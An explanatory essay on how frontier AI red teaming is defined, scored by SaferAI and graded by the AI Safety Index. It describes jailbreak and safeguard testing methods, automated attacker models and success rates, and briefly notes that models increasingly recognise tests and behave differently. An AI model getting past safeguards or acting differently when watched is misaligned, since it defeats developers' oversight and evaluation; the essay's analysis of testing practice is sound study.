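# How the Red Teaming of Frontier AI Models Is Judged, and What Separates Thorough from Perfunctory Testing

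## What red teaming is and where it sits in risk management

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its flaws before someone malicious does. In artificial intelligence, the system is usually a language model or a product built on one. The attackers may be employees, hired specialists, members of the public or other AI models, and they try to make the system produce something harmful or behave in ways its developer did not intend. Most of the public debate concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all red team theirs before release, and governments and outside raters now treat the practice as one mark of a responsible developer.

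Definitions of red teaming agree on hostile intent but differ on whether it includes fixing the flaws found. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) quotes the wording of a 2023 US executive order: "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". *STAR* (2024), a paper on red-teaming method, distinguishes red teamers, who try to get harmful answers, from ordinary users, who may get them by accident. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), by Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic, includes a further step, in which the developer updates the model to avoid the harmful outputs the team has found. A company that finds flaws but repairs none has therefore red teamed its model under the executive order's wording, but has completed only part of the process under Anthropic's.

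### One biology question, tested in several ways

Companies run many kinds of test besides red teaming, and one example question helps to distinguish them: how to get a dangerous virus to grow in a laboratory after early attempts have failed. Both a would-be attacker and some vaccine researchers would want the answer.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a fixed scoring method. The virus question becomes one of hundreds, every model receives it in the same words, and the result is the percentage of correct answers. This makes models easy to compare. But in the *International AI Safety Report*, an evidence review guided by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out that a benchmark is no longer useful for distinguishing models once most of them score near the top. They add that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and then behave differently.

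A capability evaluation measures the most a model can do. Refusals interfere with this because they hide what the model could have answered, so evaluators often put the virus question to a helpful-only model, a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. They may also give it search tools, more computing time or extra training. This effort to draw out a model's full ability is called elicitation. For hard biology questions, experts must then judge the answers. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google once had specialists assess its Gemini models' answers to 50 adversarial questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

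In a safeguard test, testers leave the model's safeguards on and try to get past them. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop misuse, such as trained refusals or a filter on the model's answers. An input that gets past the safeguards is a jailbreak, and one that works on many harmful requests, not just the virus question, is a universal jailbreak. If testers make 200 attempts and six of them extract the answer, the attack success rate is 3%. Interpreting that rate requires the capability evaluation. Weak safeguards matter much less if the model has no useful knowledge of virology, while a model with expert knowledge may need a rate far below 3%.

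Neither result shows whether a person would be better off for having the answer. Human uplift trials address that directly, by measuring how much the model helps people do something they could not otherwise do, or not as well. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend three conditions: people working with ordinary tools such as web search, the model working alone, and people working with the model. Their main measure is a ratio,

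U = (performance of people with the model) / (performance of people without it).

If 10 in 100 participants complete the task unaided and 30 in 100 complete it with the model, U is 3. If nobody can do it unaided but some can with the model, the denominator is zero and U is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning sign in itself. For ethical reasons, participants work on a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task, so the result depends on how well the stand-in predicts performance on the real one. These trials can also take months, and the company may have moved on to another model by then.

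With a bug bounty, the company offers money to outsiders who report flaws, rather than asking the model the question about the virus. Some months after release, an outsider may report a jailbreak that gets the model to answer that question.

A red team treats the question as a starting point. A tester who meets a refusal changes the approach, follows up anything odd in the reply, and may end up somewhere that no list of questions would have led. For example, an expert might notice that the model answers the virus question badly from its training alone but well once the user has supplied many technical papers. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) uses this possibility to illustrate open-ended red teaming, which is meant to discover kinds of risk that nobody has yet listed. Once models could read very long documents, material supplied during use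 could make them dangerous, and a risk assessment that considered only their training would have missed this.

This freedom to adapt is the main advantage of red teaming over benchmarks. Another is that it tests more of the system. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which draws on work at Microsoft, describes red teaming as the imitation of real attacks on whole systems, whereas a benchmark examines only the model inside. Vaccaro and colleagues see it as a weakness that the exercise usually ends as soon as the model produces harmful text. The red team has then shown that the model will answer the virus question, but not that the answer would help a novice more than an afternoon of searching the web.

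In practice these categories overlap, so the label "red teaming" alone does not establish which kind of test took place. A team that tries known jailbreaks and reports a success rate is running a safeguard test, but most companies would still call it red teaming. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) reviewed 104 research papers on red teaming and jailbreaking and sorted them into four broad approaches, ranging from people typing prompts by hand to researchers tampering with a model's training. They also found that some early company work described as red teaming was closer to free exploration of what a new model could do.

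### From war games to a public promise

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in the term to Kriegsspiel, a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. In the Cold War exercises that the RAND Corporation ran for the US government, red stood for the Soviet Union. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Defense Department set up formal red teams to challenge their own side's assumptions, a broader task than breaking things. Computer security had taken up the idea earlier. The US National Security Agency used red teams in the 1980s to test classified systems, and in the 1990s companies hired "tiger teams" of specialists for similar work.

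AI developers adopted red teaming late. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) recommended that organisations building AI run red-teaming exercises and share their methods. It added that a red team makes a company's safety claims more believable only to the extent that good practices exist and the company can show that it uses them. OpenAI began using external red teamers for its frontier releases in 2022, with the image generator DALL-E 2.

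Two papers from that year set the pattern for language models. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, by Perez, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), describes an automated method in which one model wrote questions, the target chatbot answered them, and a classifier marked the offensive replies. Half a million questions produced 18,444 offensive replies, a rate of 3.7%. When the researchers trained the questioning model to provoke offence, the rate rose above 40%, but 78% of its questions now contained the word "invisible" because the model was repeating one successful trick. The researchers presented the method as a complement to manual testing and did not promise that it would find every serious oversight.

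Ganguli and colleagues recruited 324 crowdworkers, who held short conversations with models of three sizes and four types and tried to make them say harmful things. The team published all 38,961 attacks. Models trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they grew larger, while the other types showed no such trend. Roughly 50 of the workers produced about 80% of the attacks, so the data reflect the habits of a small group.

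Both set-ups could have missed a fluent, accurate answer to the virus question. The classifier in DeepMind's main experiment looked for offensive language, and Anthropic did not know what expertise its crowdworkers had. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledged that they had often been unsure how to proceed, and they published their instructions and statistical methods in the hope that the field would develop shared standards.

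Political commitments to red teaming came before the standards for it. In July 2023 several AI companies made voluntary commitments to the US government, and the first item in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) is internal and external red teaming. The companies promised to disclose their red-teaming procedures and to pay particular attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyberattacks, models' use of tools, self-replication, and bias. The document lists bug bounties separately because weaknesses may remain even after robust red teaming.

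The July text of these promises applied to models more powerful than any then on the market. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), set the threshold by each company's own most advanced model, so a company well behind the leaders could also have models in scope. The executive order followed later in 2023 and mentioned red teaming eight times. President Trump rescinded it in January 2025, but by then many companies had included red teaming in their own written policies.

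### Two jobs within risk management

Red teaming is one activity within risk management, and its value depends on how the rest of the process uses the findings. Campos and colleagues describe that process in four parts, drawing on aviation and nuclear power. Most of them are at SaferAI, an organisation that also rates AI companies.

Risk identification comes first. The developer reviews the risks already in the literature, searches for unknown ones, and builds risk models, which are step-by-step accounts of how an AI model could lead to a particular harm. For the virus question, a risk model might describe a person with some training who obtains materials, gets stuck, overcomes the obstacle with the AI model's help, and causes an outbreak. Experts can try to estimate the probability of each step.

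In risk analysis and evaluation, the developer decides how much risk is tolerable and turns that decision into measurable thresholds. For example, Campos and colleagues describe tolerating at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The developer pairs a threshold for a "key risk indicator", which measures danger (such as the model's score on a set of virology tasks), with one for a "key control indicator", which measures protection (such as how easily people can jailbreak the model). If the virology score passes its threshold, the protection must reach a matching level. If the developer cannot achieve that, it stops development until it can.

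Risk treatment means putting protections in place and monitoring whether they keep working. These protections include filters, refusals, checks on customers and security against theft of the model. Risk governance sets out who makes decisions about risk and who checks them, from the senior manager responsible for a given risk up to the board. It also covers outside auditors, whom AI companies already use for red teaming. An external evaluator is a tester from outside the company in any of these roles.

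Red teaming enters this scheme at two points. During identification, testers use open-ended red teaming to look for dangers missing from the risk models. Once safeguards exist, testers attack them to see whether they reach the required level. Campos and colleagues use "red teaming" only for the search for unknown risks, and treat jailbreak resistance as a control indicator to measure. Most companies would use the term for both. Bengio and colleagues note that developers' plans often rely on red teaming to judge the risk that remains after safeguards are in place.

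Searching for unknown risks and checking safeguards require different people and produce different results. The search needs curious experts with few instructions, and it succeeds when they find something surprising. To check safeguards, a company needs skilled attackers with a definite target, and the result is a rate it can compare with a threshold. A company can do either job well and neglect the other. For example, months of attacks on the filter that blocks virus questions will not reveal a danger that nobody thought to filter.

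Bengio and colleagues use the same four parts but list red teaming under analysis and evaluation. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) follows international standards and uses five stages: planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. It treats governance separately, as something that applies to all five stages. Where red teaming is classified matters little, as long as somebody does both jobs.

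### What companies promise, what they report, and the charge of theater

The public learns how companies test their models and manage the risks mainly from two kinds of document. A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will identify, measure and limit severe risks from its models. Its commitments cover models in general and are often conditional. For example, a company may promise to add certain safeguards if a model can meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers agreed to publish such frameworks. A system card is the report a company publishes with a particular model, describing its tests and their results.

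Raters have to decide whether to judge a company's red teaming by what its framework promises or by the testing its system cards report. SaferAI's ratings score a company's commitments, while the AI Safety Index, from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, grades the testing a company did. The two can differ, because a company may never carry out the expert red teaming it promised, or may report good testing that no policy required and that it is free to drop next time. System cards would be better evidence if they gave more detail. Vaccaro and colleagues complain that many red-teaming campaigns leave behind only a terse summary, with too little about method for anyone to repeat the work. It may even be unclear which version of the model was tested, since testers often receive a checkpoint, a version saved during development, which may differ from the one customers get.

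Two companies can therefore both write "we red teamed the model" and mean very different things. Feffer and colleagues found such differences among six red-teaming exercises from the early years of chatbots, five run by individual AI companies and one held at the hacker conference DEF CON. In two cases, red teaming reportedly lasted six or seven months before release. In others, crowdsourced testers spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task, and some kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce. Some organisations ran a single round, while others used early findings to decide where to look next. Only half of the cases had public examples of what testers found. Every exercise uncovered problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision to withhold the model.

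Feffer and colleagues concluded from this that treating red teaming as the answer to every regulatory worry about a model's safety comes close to security theater, a term for measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. Red teaming has faced this criticism ever since. When a company publishes neither the flaws it found nor the fixes it made, red teaming can become little more than a stamp of approval.

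Feffer and colleagues' criticism of red teaming is narrower than its fame suggests. In all six cases, red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, and they wanted more of it, with better structure. They worked only from what companies had disclosed, and conceded that companies may do good work privately. But outsiders have no reason to give companies credit for private testing if they cannot tell whether it was thorough or perfunctory.

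Among later critics, Majumdar and colleagues argue that red teaming becomes "performative" when nobody tracks the findings, fixes them and checks the fixes. Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, go further and hold that no amount of red teaming can guarantee safety, because testers can only sample a model's possible behaviour. That seems right, even for the best red team. A clean result, meaning a test that found no failures, is not proof of safety, whether it follows seven months of expert attack or forty minutes of half-hearted testing. The longer expert test is surely better evidence, but it is hard in practice to say how much better and how an outsider could tell.

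Feffer and colleagues proposed a list of questions to ask about any red-teaming exercise, including which version of the model the team attacked, what access, time and expertise it had, and who was responsible for fixing the problems it found. They left rubrics for judging quality from the answers to later work.

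## How SaferAI scores a company's commitment to red teaming

In October 2024 SaferAI, a French non-profit, published its first ratings of how well AI companies manage risk. Chow (2024) reported the results for TIME in *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*. SaferAI judged six companies on their red teaming, threat modelling and plans for reducing risk, and gave each a score out of 5. Anthropic came first with 2.2, which was rated "moderate". OpenAI and Google DeepMind were rated "weak", Meta and Mistral AI were rated "very weak", and xAI scored 0.

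TIME's first version of the story misdescribed how SaferAI had arrived at the grades, and the magazine issued a correction the same day. SaferAI's researchers had assessed the companies' red-teaming procedures by reading what the companies had published, and had not red teamed any models themselves. This explains xAI's zero. Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, told Chow that xAI had published almost nothing about risk management and that he hoped to raise the grade once it did. So even in this first round, a low score could mean that a company tested poorly or only that it had published little about its testing.

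### Why later ratings cover only safety frameworks

For the 2024 ratings, the researchers used every public document they could find, including system cards and research papers. Since then, they have used only safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of the newer method and scores the 12 companies that had published frameworks after the Seoul summit.

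Stelling and colleagues give three reasons for the change. A framework is a formal commitment to keep doing something, whereas a system card may only record what a company did once, for one model. Companies also differ greatly in how much they publish, so a rater who counts everything may favour the large ones. And system cards are difficult to score consistently because they vary so much in detail, even between models from the same company.

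These are good reasons, but the change is a particular problem for red teaming. A rater who sets system cards aside can compare companies' promises fairly but loses most of the public evidence of what testers did. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reports that when SaferAI released a round of framework ratings in July 2025, Google DeepMind objected that they left out some of its safety work. The ratings did leave out some of that work, by design.

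### What a company has to promise

SaferAI looks for open-ended red teaming under risk identification, the first of the four parts of risk management that Campos and colleagues describe. The criteria have changed slightly over time. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) includes grading sheets on safety frameworks, and the Future of Life Institute has also published a SaferAI score sheet from July 2025, which covers five companies. That sheet has five criteria for open-ended red teaming:

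- an adequate method for the company's own team, including its resources, its time and its access to the model;
- the right expertise within that team to recognise hazards;
- the right expertise among outside testers;
- adequate resources, time and access for those outsiders;
- a commitment not to interfere with what the outsiders find.

Stelling and colleagues merged most of this into two criteria, one for the company's own team and one for outsiders. Both use the same three-part checklist. First, the company must commit to a process dedicated to finding unknown risks and run it before deploying a model. The process may look for a new type of risk or a new route to a familiar one, such as the long documents in the virology example. Second, the company must describe the resources, time and access testers will have, and justify why these are adequate. Third, it must state what expertise the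 work requires and justify its claim that the testers have it.

Few companies write anything like this. A sentence such as "we work with experts to explore emerging risks" covers only part of the first item. To score well, a company would have to write, for example, that four virologists and two security researchers will spend five weeks with a helpful-only model before each major release, and then explain why five weeks is enough.

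Each criterion receives one of seven scores. A company that never mentions the practice gets 0%, and one that barely acknowledges it gets 10%. Partial coverage with sparse detail gets 25%, and a structured approach with important gaps gets 50%. Substantial detail gets 75%, comprehensive detail gets 90%, and an exemplary standard gets 100%. The steps are smaller at the ends of the scale because, Stelling and colleagues argue, telling absence from a minimal presence takes more precision than making distinctions in the middle. A commitment worded as "we may consider" scores lower than one worded as "we will".

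The descriptions of the upper scores are slightly odd. At 75%, for instance, implementation "appears thorough with minor gaps remaining", but the scorers see only the framework, so in practice a 75% means that the plan seems thorough.

One researcher did the initial scoring for governance and another did the rest, then two more checked the results for consistency. SaferAI published its reasoning for each of the 780 scores (65 criteria for each of 12 companies), along with the passages it relied on and a suggestion for improvement. A company that got 25% on a criterion but thinks it deserved 50% can therefore see what to dispute.

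### What the promise is worth

The overall score is a weighted average. Each of the four parts of risk management counts for 25%, and open-ended red teaming makes up 20% of risk identification. Its share of the total is therefore 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05, or 5 points out of 100. Within those 5 points, the company's own team accounts for 70% and outsiders for 30%. These weights are the same in the July 2025 sheet and in Stelling and colleagues' paper, so a company's points for open-ended red teaming are

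points = 5 × (0.70 × internal score + 0.30 × outside score).

Suppose a company scores 75% for describing its internal team in substantial detail, but only 25% for a vague line about outsiders. The bracket comes to 0.525 + 0.075 = 0.60, so the company receives 3 points out of 5.

Under a separate criterion, a company should update its risk models if red teamers discover a new danger. This criterion counts for 15% of risk-modelling methodology, which is 40% of risk modelling, which is 40% of risk identification, which is 25% of the total score. It is therefore worth 0.6 points out of 100 (0.25 × 0.40 × 0.40 × 0.15 = 0.006).

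Five points is a relatively large share, because SaferAI divides its 100 points among 65 criteria, and only three of them have a larger fixed weight than the 3.5 points for an internal open-ended team. Still, a company could in theory score 95 without ever promising to look for unknown risks. The 0.6 points are harder to defend, because a red team's discovery does little good if nobody changes the risk models and the thresholds and safeguards that depend on them stay as they were. A company can earn more, about 0.8 points, for "tone from the top", meaning language that shows a strong commitment to managing risk.

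The promise not to interfere with outsiders' findings also counts for less than it did. In the July sheet, it was part of open-ended red teaming and worth about half a point. The later paper moves it from red teaming to the transparency of evaluation results, where it covers outside reports on both dangerous capabilities and safeguards and is worth 0.19 points. All 12 companies score 0% on it.

### Points for attacking safeguards

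Red teamers also attack safeguards to test them, and SaferAI gives credit for this work under other headings. The table shows the criteria from Stelling and colleagues most directly relevant to either kind of red teaming, with points calculated from their weights.

| What the company commits to | Points available | Highest score of any company |
|---|---|---|
| Its own open-ended search for unknown risks | 3.5 | 10% |
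| An open-ended search by outsiders | 1.5 | 10% |
| Updating risk models with red-teaming findings | 0.6 | 10% |
| A measurable target for safeguards, such as a maximum jailbreak rate | 0.9 | 10% |
| Outside verification that safeguards meet their target | up to 4.4 | 25% |
| Outside replication of safeguard tests | 1.5 | 50% |
| Letting outside evaluators report independently | 0.2 | 0% |

Outside verification is the most valuable item in the table, and Stelling and colleagues give external red teaming of safeguards as their example. A company normally earns its points for safeguards by defining them precisely and giving evidence that they will be strong enough. If its score for outside verification is higher than the average of those two, that score replaces the average. The reasoning is that a company can reach the same goal by different routes, and a good outside test can make up for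 weak internal evidence.

Outside verification has not yet raised any company's total. OpenAI and G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, each score 25% for it because they describe it but leave it to their own discretion. Anthropic scores 10%. All three already average higher on their own safeguards, so these scores make no difference. If OpenAI had firmly promised external red teaming with published reports, and earned 75% for it, its safeguard score would have risen from 40% to 75%, adding about 1.5 points to its total.

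The measurable target matters more than its 0.9 points suggest, because without one a company can call almost any attack success rate acceptable. Stelling and colleagues give the example of a jailbreak success rate that must stay below 1%, and report that no company specifies such a target.

### How the twelve companies scored

Overall scores range from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Low scores are unsurprising because Stelling and colleagues present their criteria as an ideal drawn from industries that have had decades to develop their practices. The results for unknown risks stand out even among these low scores.

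| Company | Overall | Risk identification | Finding unknown risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 0% |
| G42 | 24% | 17% | 7% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% | 0% |
| Amazon | 18% | 11% | 10% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 0% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 14% | 7% |
| Magic | 11% | 12% | 0% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | 0% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 0% |

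Nine of the 12 companies score nothing in the last column, and the other three barely score. Amazon and G42 indicate that red teaming may bring new risks to light, and NVIDIA mentions that it may test for "emerging risks". Amazon's 10% adds half a point to its total. The two companies at the top of the ranking are both at zero. (SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which it discloses, and G42 came third overall.)

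Stelling and colleagues also calculate a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it copied the best commitment any of the 12 companies has made on each criterion. The ceiling is 51% overall and 75% for governance, but only 10% for finding unknown risks. A company could borrow a competitor's wording on risk committees or external audits, but no competitor has a strong commitment to open-ended red teaming for it to copy.

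The first version of OpenAI's framework strongly emphasized a process for finding "unknown unknowns", meaning categories of catastrophic risk that nobody had yet identified. OpenAI later removed this emphasis, and Stelling and colleagues say the company would have scored higher on risk identification if it had kept it. SaferAI's method is good at catching dropped promises like this one, which someone who read only OpenAI's system cards might never learn about.

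A company's score can depend heavily on where a promise appears. Meta gets 0% for finding unknown risks before release, but the highest score of any company for finding new ones after release, because it describes periodic threat-modelling exercises and workshops. Searching for new risks after release is worth much less than searching before it, at most 1.25 points including the follow-up. This weighting makes sense because a danger found before release has not yet reached the public. Still, the gap between zero and first place probably exaggerates the difference between Meta and its competitors.

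Comparisons over time also need care. Stelling and colleagues say they keep their methodology "fixed over time" so that outsiders can track progress, but the red-teaming criteria went from five in the July 2025 sheet to two in the paper. OpenAI's score for open-ended red teaming fell from 3% to 0%, and Meta's score for risk modelling fell from 69% to 41%. Some of these changes may reflect the scorers' revised judgment more than anything the companies did. The scores also have a cut-off date, so they cover version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, but not version 3, which replaced it in February 2026.

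### The case of Anthropic's 2022 red teaming

Anthropic is a good test of whether companies should be scored on their promises alone. In 2022 it released one of the most detailed accounts of red teaming by any AI company (Ganguli et al.), yet its May 2025 framework scored 0% for open-ended red teaming, both internal and external.

Stelling and colleagues discuss this case, writing that it is unclear whether they should credit a practice that was described in 2022 but does not appear in the company's current framework, because the research "may reflect a discontinued experiment rather than sustained practice". The 2022 paper, though good evidence about Anthropic at the time, is therefore poor evidence about what the company will do before its next release.

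I think they are right about this case, also because even a promise to repeat the 2022 exercise would probably have earned only partial credit. SaferAI requires a company to explain why its testers have the expertise to spot hazards, and Anthropic did not know what expertise its crowdworkers had. The crowdworkers were also trying to make a chatbot say harmful things rather than looking for kinds of danger that nobody has listed.

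Suppose a company runs an open-ended red-teaming exercise before every release, with well-chosen experts and plenty of time, and describes each one in a system card but never mentions the practice in its framework. SaferAI would give it 0%, while a rival that promised the same exercise in detail but never ran it could get 90%. These scores would badly mislead anyone who wants to know which company is more likely to notice a new danger.

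Stelling and colleagues accept that their scores may be too low for companies that do good work but write little about it, and too high for companies that promise much and do little. They cite xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without a system card, although its framework had committed it to sharing evaluation results. They say outsiders cannot tell these two kinds of company apart without independent audits.

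Their defence is that companies should document these practices publicly. On that view, a low score is a fair judgment of the framework, whatever the company does in private. This seems reasonable if the purpose of a framework is to let outsiders hold a company to account. Anthropic could stop all open-ended red teaming without breaking any promise in the framework that SaferAI scored, and regulators, investors and customers have good reason to care about that. The defence is much less convincing if the score is used to judge whether a company's red teaming is thorough.

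SaferAI places Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, by 21% to 20%, but AI Lab Watch, a website that also considers companies' research and system cards, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to Meta's more explicit commitments on risk modelling and monitoring, and to Google DeepMind's frequent use of phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". They regard the two ratings as complementary because they measure different things.

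California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still unclear. If the state enforces the law, a detailed promise to red team becomes better evidence that the red teaming will happen. But the promise also exposes the company to fines, so a cautious lawyer may advise it to promise less. SaferAI's scores push in the opposite direction, because a company that promises less loses points. It is hard to say how strong either pressure is, and a large AI company could easily afford the fine.

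### Presence and quality

The scores would have a more basic limitation even if every company kept its word. Stelling and colleagues say they assess whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is any good. A company could commit to outside auditors, for example, and then choose ones who lack expertise or independence, and the scorers would have no way of knowing.

The problem is slightly less severe for red teaming than that admission suggests. The checklist includes resources, time, access and expertise, which are a large part of what makes a red team good, and the company has to justify its choices. A plan to give two generalists an afternoon would look inadequate. But the scorers cannot check whether the justification is true. Five weeks may be enough time to test one model but far too little for another, and judging this takes experience attacking similar models.

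The scores themselves are also open to disagreement. Stelling and colleagues concede that the line between "partially addressed" at 25% and "moderately addressed" at 50% is not sharp. For internal open-ended red teaming, the difference between those two ratings is almost 0.9 points, nearly the whole gap between OpenAI and Anthropic at the top of the table. A one-point difference deserves little weight, particularly since SaferAI's own summary and detailed tables sometimes differ by that much.

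An alternative is to score frameworks on broader qualities and leave more to expert judgment. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes seven criteria, with 21 indicators to make them more concrete. Each criterion gets a letter grade from A to F. The rubric has no weights, so the grades don't combine into a single total for ranking companies, and a high grade on one criterion can't offset a low grade on another.

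Stelling and colleagues object that broad criteria such as "robustness" cover something important but don't specify which practices would satisfy them. A company that receives a D for robustness may not know what to fix, whereas one that scores 0% for open-ended red teaming can see from the checklist what it needs to write. They also note that Alaga and colleagues did not apply their proposed rubric to any company.

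The broader rubric has an advantage for red teaming, because an expert who gives a letter grade can treat the same omission as minor in one framework and disqualifying in another. Under SaferAI's scheme, a company loses exactly 5 points for failing to look for unknown risks, whether its list of known risks is excellent or full of gaps. But two experts using the broader rubric may well disagree, and a company that dislikes its grade will find it much harder to work out the reason for it.

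## How the AI Safety Index grades the testing a company did

The Future of Life Institute also has experts give letter grades, but they grade the testing a company has carried out as well as its published promises. The institute has released four editions of its AI Safety Index since November 2024, the latest in July 2026, which its home page still featured in early December. In principle, the index is a better guide than SaferAI's scores to how well a company red teams its models, because reviewers are supposed to base the Risk Assessment grade on "implemented assessments, not stated commitments".

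### From evidence to a grade

The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. Institute staff collected system cards, research papers, benchmark results and press reports up to June 3, 2026, and sent the companies a 35-question survey. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, though xAI had answered for every earlier edition.

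Seven reviewers, most of them academics, then graded the companies in the domains that matched their expertise. A reviewer gives one grade for a whole domain, and the institute sets no weights for the indicators within it. One reviewer can therefore treat outside testing as decisive while another hardly considers it. The institute converts the letters to numbers (4.0 for an A, 3.0 for a B and so on down to 0 for an F, with about 0.3 more or less for a plus or minus) and takes two averages:

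domain score = (sum of the reviewers' grades) / (number of reviewers)

overall score = (sum of the six domain scores) / 6

If three reviewers give a company B-, C+ and C for Risk Assessment, its score is (2.7 + 2.3 + 2.0) / 3 = 2.33, which is a C+.

Risk Assessment therefore makes up only a sixth of the overall score. The other domains include matters such as watermarking, whistleblower policies, military contracts and whether the company answered the institute's survey. OpenAI scored 2.28 overall with a C+ in Risk Assessment. An A would have added about 0.28, leaving it still behind Anthropic's 2.66. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns against treating the scores as certificates of how safely a particular model performs. The overall score doesn't certify good red teaming either, so a reader interested in testing will learn more from the Risk Assessment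 grade.

### Where red teaming fits among the six indicators

None of the six Risk Assessment indicators covers red teaming alone, but most of them bear on it.

| Indicator | What reviewers look for | Connection to red teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability evaluations | Systematic tests for abilities such as helping to make weapons or carry out cyberattacks | Often includes red teaming by experts |
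| Elicitation | A clear account of how testers drew out the model's full ability | Shows how hard the testers tried |
| Human uplift trials | Controlled experiments with people who do and do not have the model's help | A separate method |
| Independent review of safety evaluations | Outside experts who check the company's own tests | Can cover the company's red teaming |
| External testing before release | Outsiders with meaningful access to the model | Includes red teaming by outsiders |
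| Bug bounties | Rewards for people who report jailbreaks and similar flaws | Lets outsiders attack the model, often after release |

The Index covers a company's own red teaming mostly under the first indicator. For example, Anthropic had nine biology experts and two chemistry experts red team Claude Opus 4.7 to see how much it could help with known weapons. They found that the model was good at combining published research but weak at tasks that required a new approach, and that it needed a lot of guidance to get through a catastrophic scenario.

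Anthropic summarises such an exercise in a system card, and the institute's staff condense the card into a few lines on a grading sheet for the reviewers. The reviewers can compare the number of experts and the main findings across companies, but they do not see what the experts asked or when they gave up.

The grading sheets omit some red teaming. In its survey answers, OpenAI reports that two outside groups, Gray Swan and FAR.AI, searched for universal jailbreaks. This is red teaming in the strictest sense, but the sheet on external testing mentions neither group. The panel also received the survey answers, so a careful reviewer could have found this work there.

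Because the index counts only a company's current flagship model, it can also leave out relevant testing. No company ran a human uplift trial on the model under assessment, which the institute treats as a serious gap across the industry. But Anthropic had run two such trials on Opus 4.6, the immediate predecessor of its assessed model, Opus 4.7. How well those results apply to Opus 4.7 depends on how much the two models differ, and a reviewer could reasonably give some credit for them.

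### The scale and the grades

The institute gives reviewers a short description of each grade. An A requires comprehensive, state-of-the-art testing that others can reproduce and independent experts have reviewed, and a model with no serious potential for harm. A B means robust testing with limited outside review, and good control of serious harms. A C means partial, uneven testing with little outside input, and control of most serious harms. A D means fragmented, weak testing with no outside review, and poor control of serious harms. An F means the company has no credible assessment and leaves serious harms uncontrolled.

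This scale combines the quality of the testing with the danger that remains, and a company can do well on one and badly on the other. Suppose a red team does excellent work and discovers that a model can guide a novice through the virus question. The testing deserves high marks, but on a literal reading the company can't get an A, because its model has serious potential for harm. A company that tested a less capable model equally well could still get an A. Reviewers can use their judgment, but the description gives them little help with this case.

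The table shows the Risk Assessment grades alongside those from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

| Company | Model assessed in summer 2026 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | B | C+ |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | B | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | C+ | C+ |
| Meta | Muse Spark | D | D+ |
| xAI | Grok 4.1 | D | D- |
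| Z.ai | GLM-5 | D+ | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | Qwen 3.5 Max | D | F |
| DeepSeek | V4 | D | F |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3 | not included | F |

Although three companies share a C+, the Future of Life Institute names OpenAI as the leader, citing its broader set of tests and its range of outside testers. One reviewer found "gaping holes" in xAI's assessment, which had no data on whether its model could do AI research. The grading sheets for the companies with an F are almost empty. Z.ai did publish a score of 43.2% on CyberGym, a benchmark for finding software vulnerabilities that Anthropic also uses. But the company drew no conclusion about risk from the score, so the institute did not count it as risk assessment.

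Six of the eight companies graded in both editions received a lower grade in the summer. An outsider cannot tell from the published grades whether testing got worse or marking got stricter, because the companies had released new models, a new reviewer had joined the panel, and the institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential.

### Testing the model and reviewing the tests

The institute names outside testers who examined the models of four of the nine companies, but it found no company that had commissioned an independent review of its own safety evaluations. Such a review examines the company's tests and the conclusions it drew from them.

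Suppose a company's red team tried 200 times to get an answer to the virus question, succeeded six times, and concluded that the safeguards were strong enough. An outside tester would make new attempts, whereas an independent reviewer would ask for the records of the original 200. The reviewer would check whether the team really made that many attempts, whether it tested the version customers will use, whether the people who marked the answers knew enough virology to recognise a correct one, and whether a 3% success rate supports the company's conclusion.

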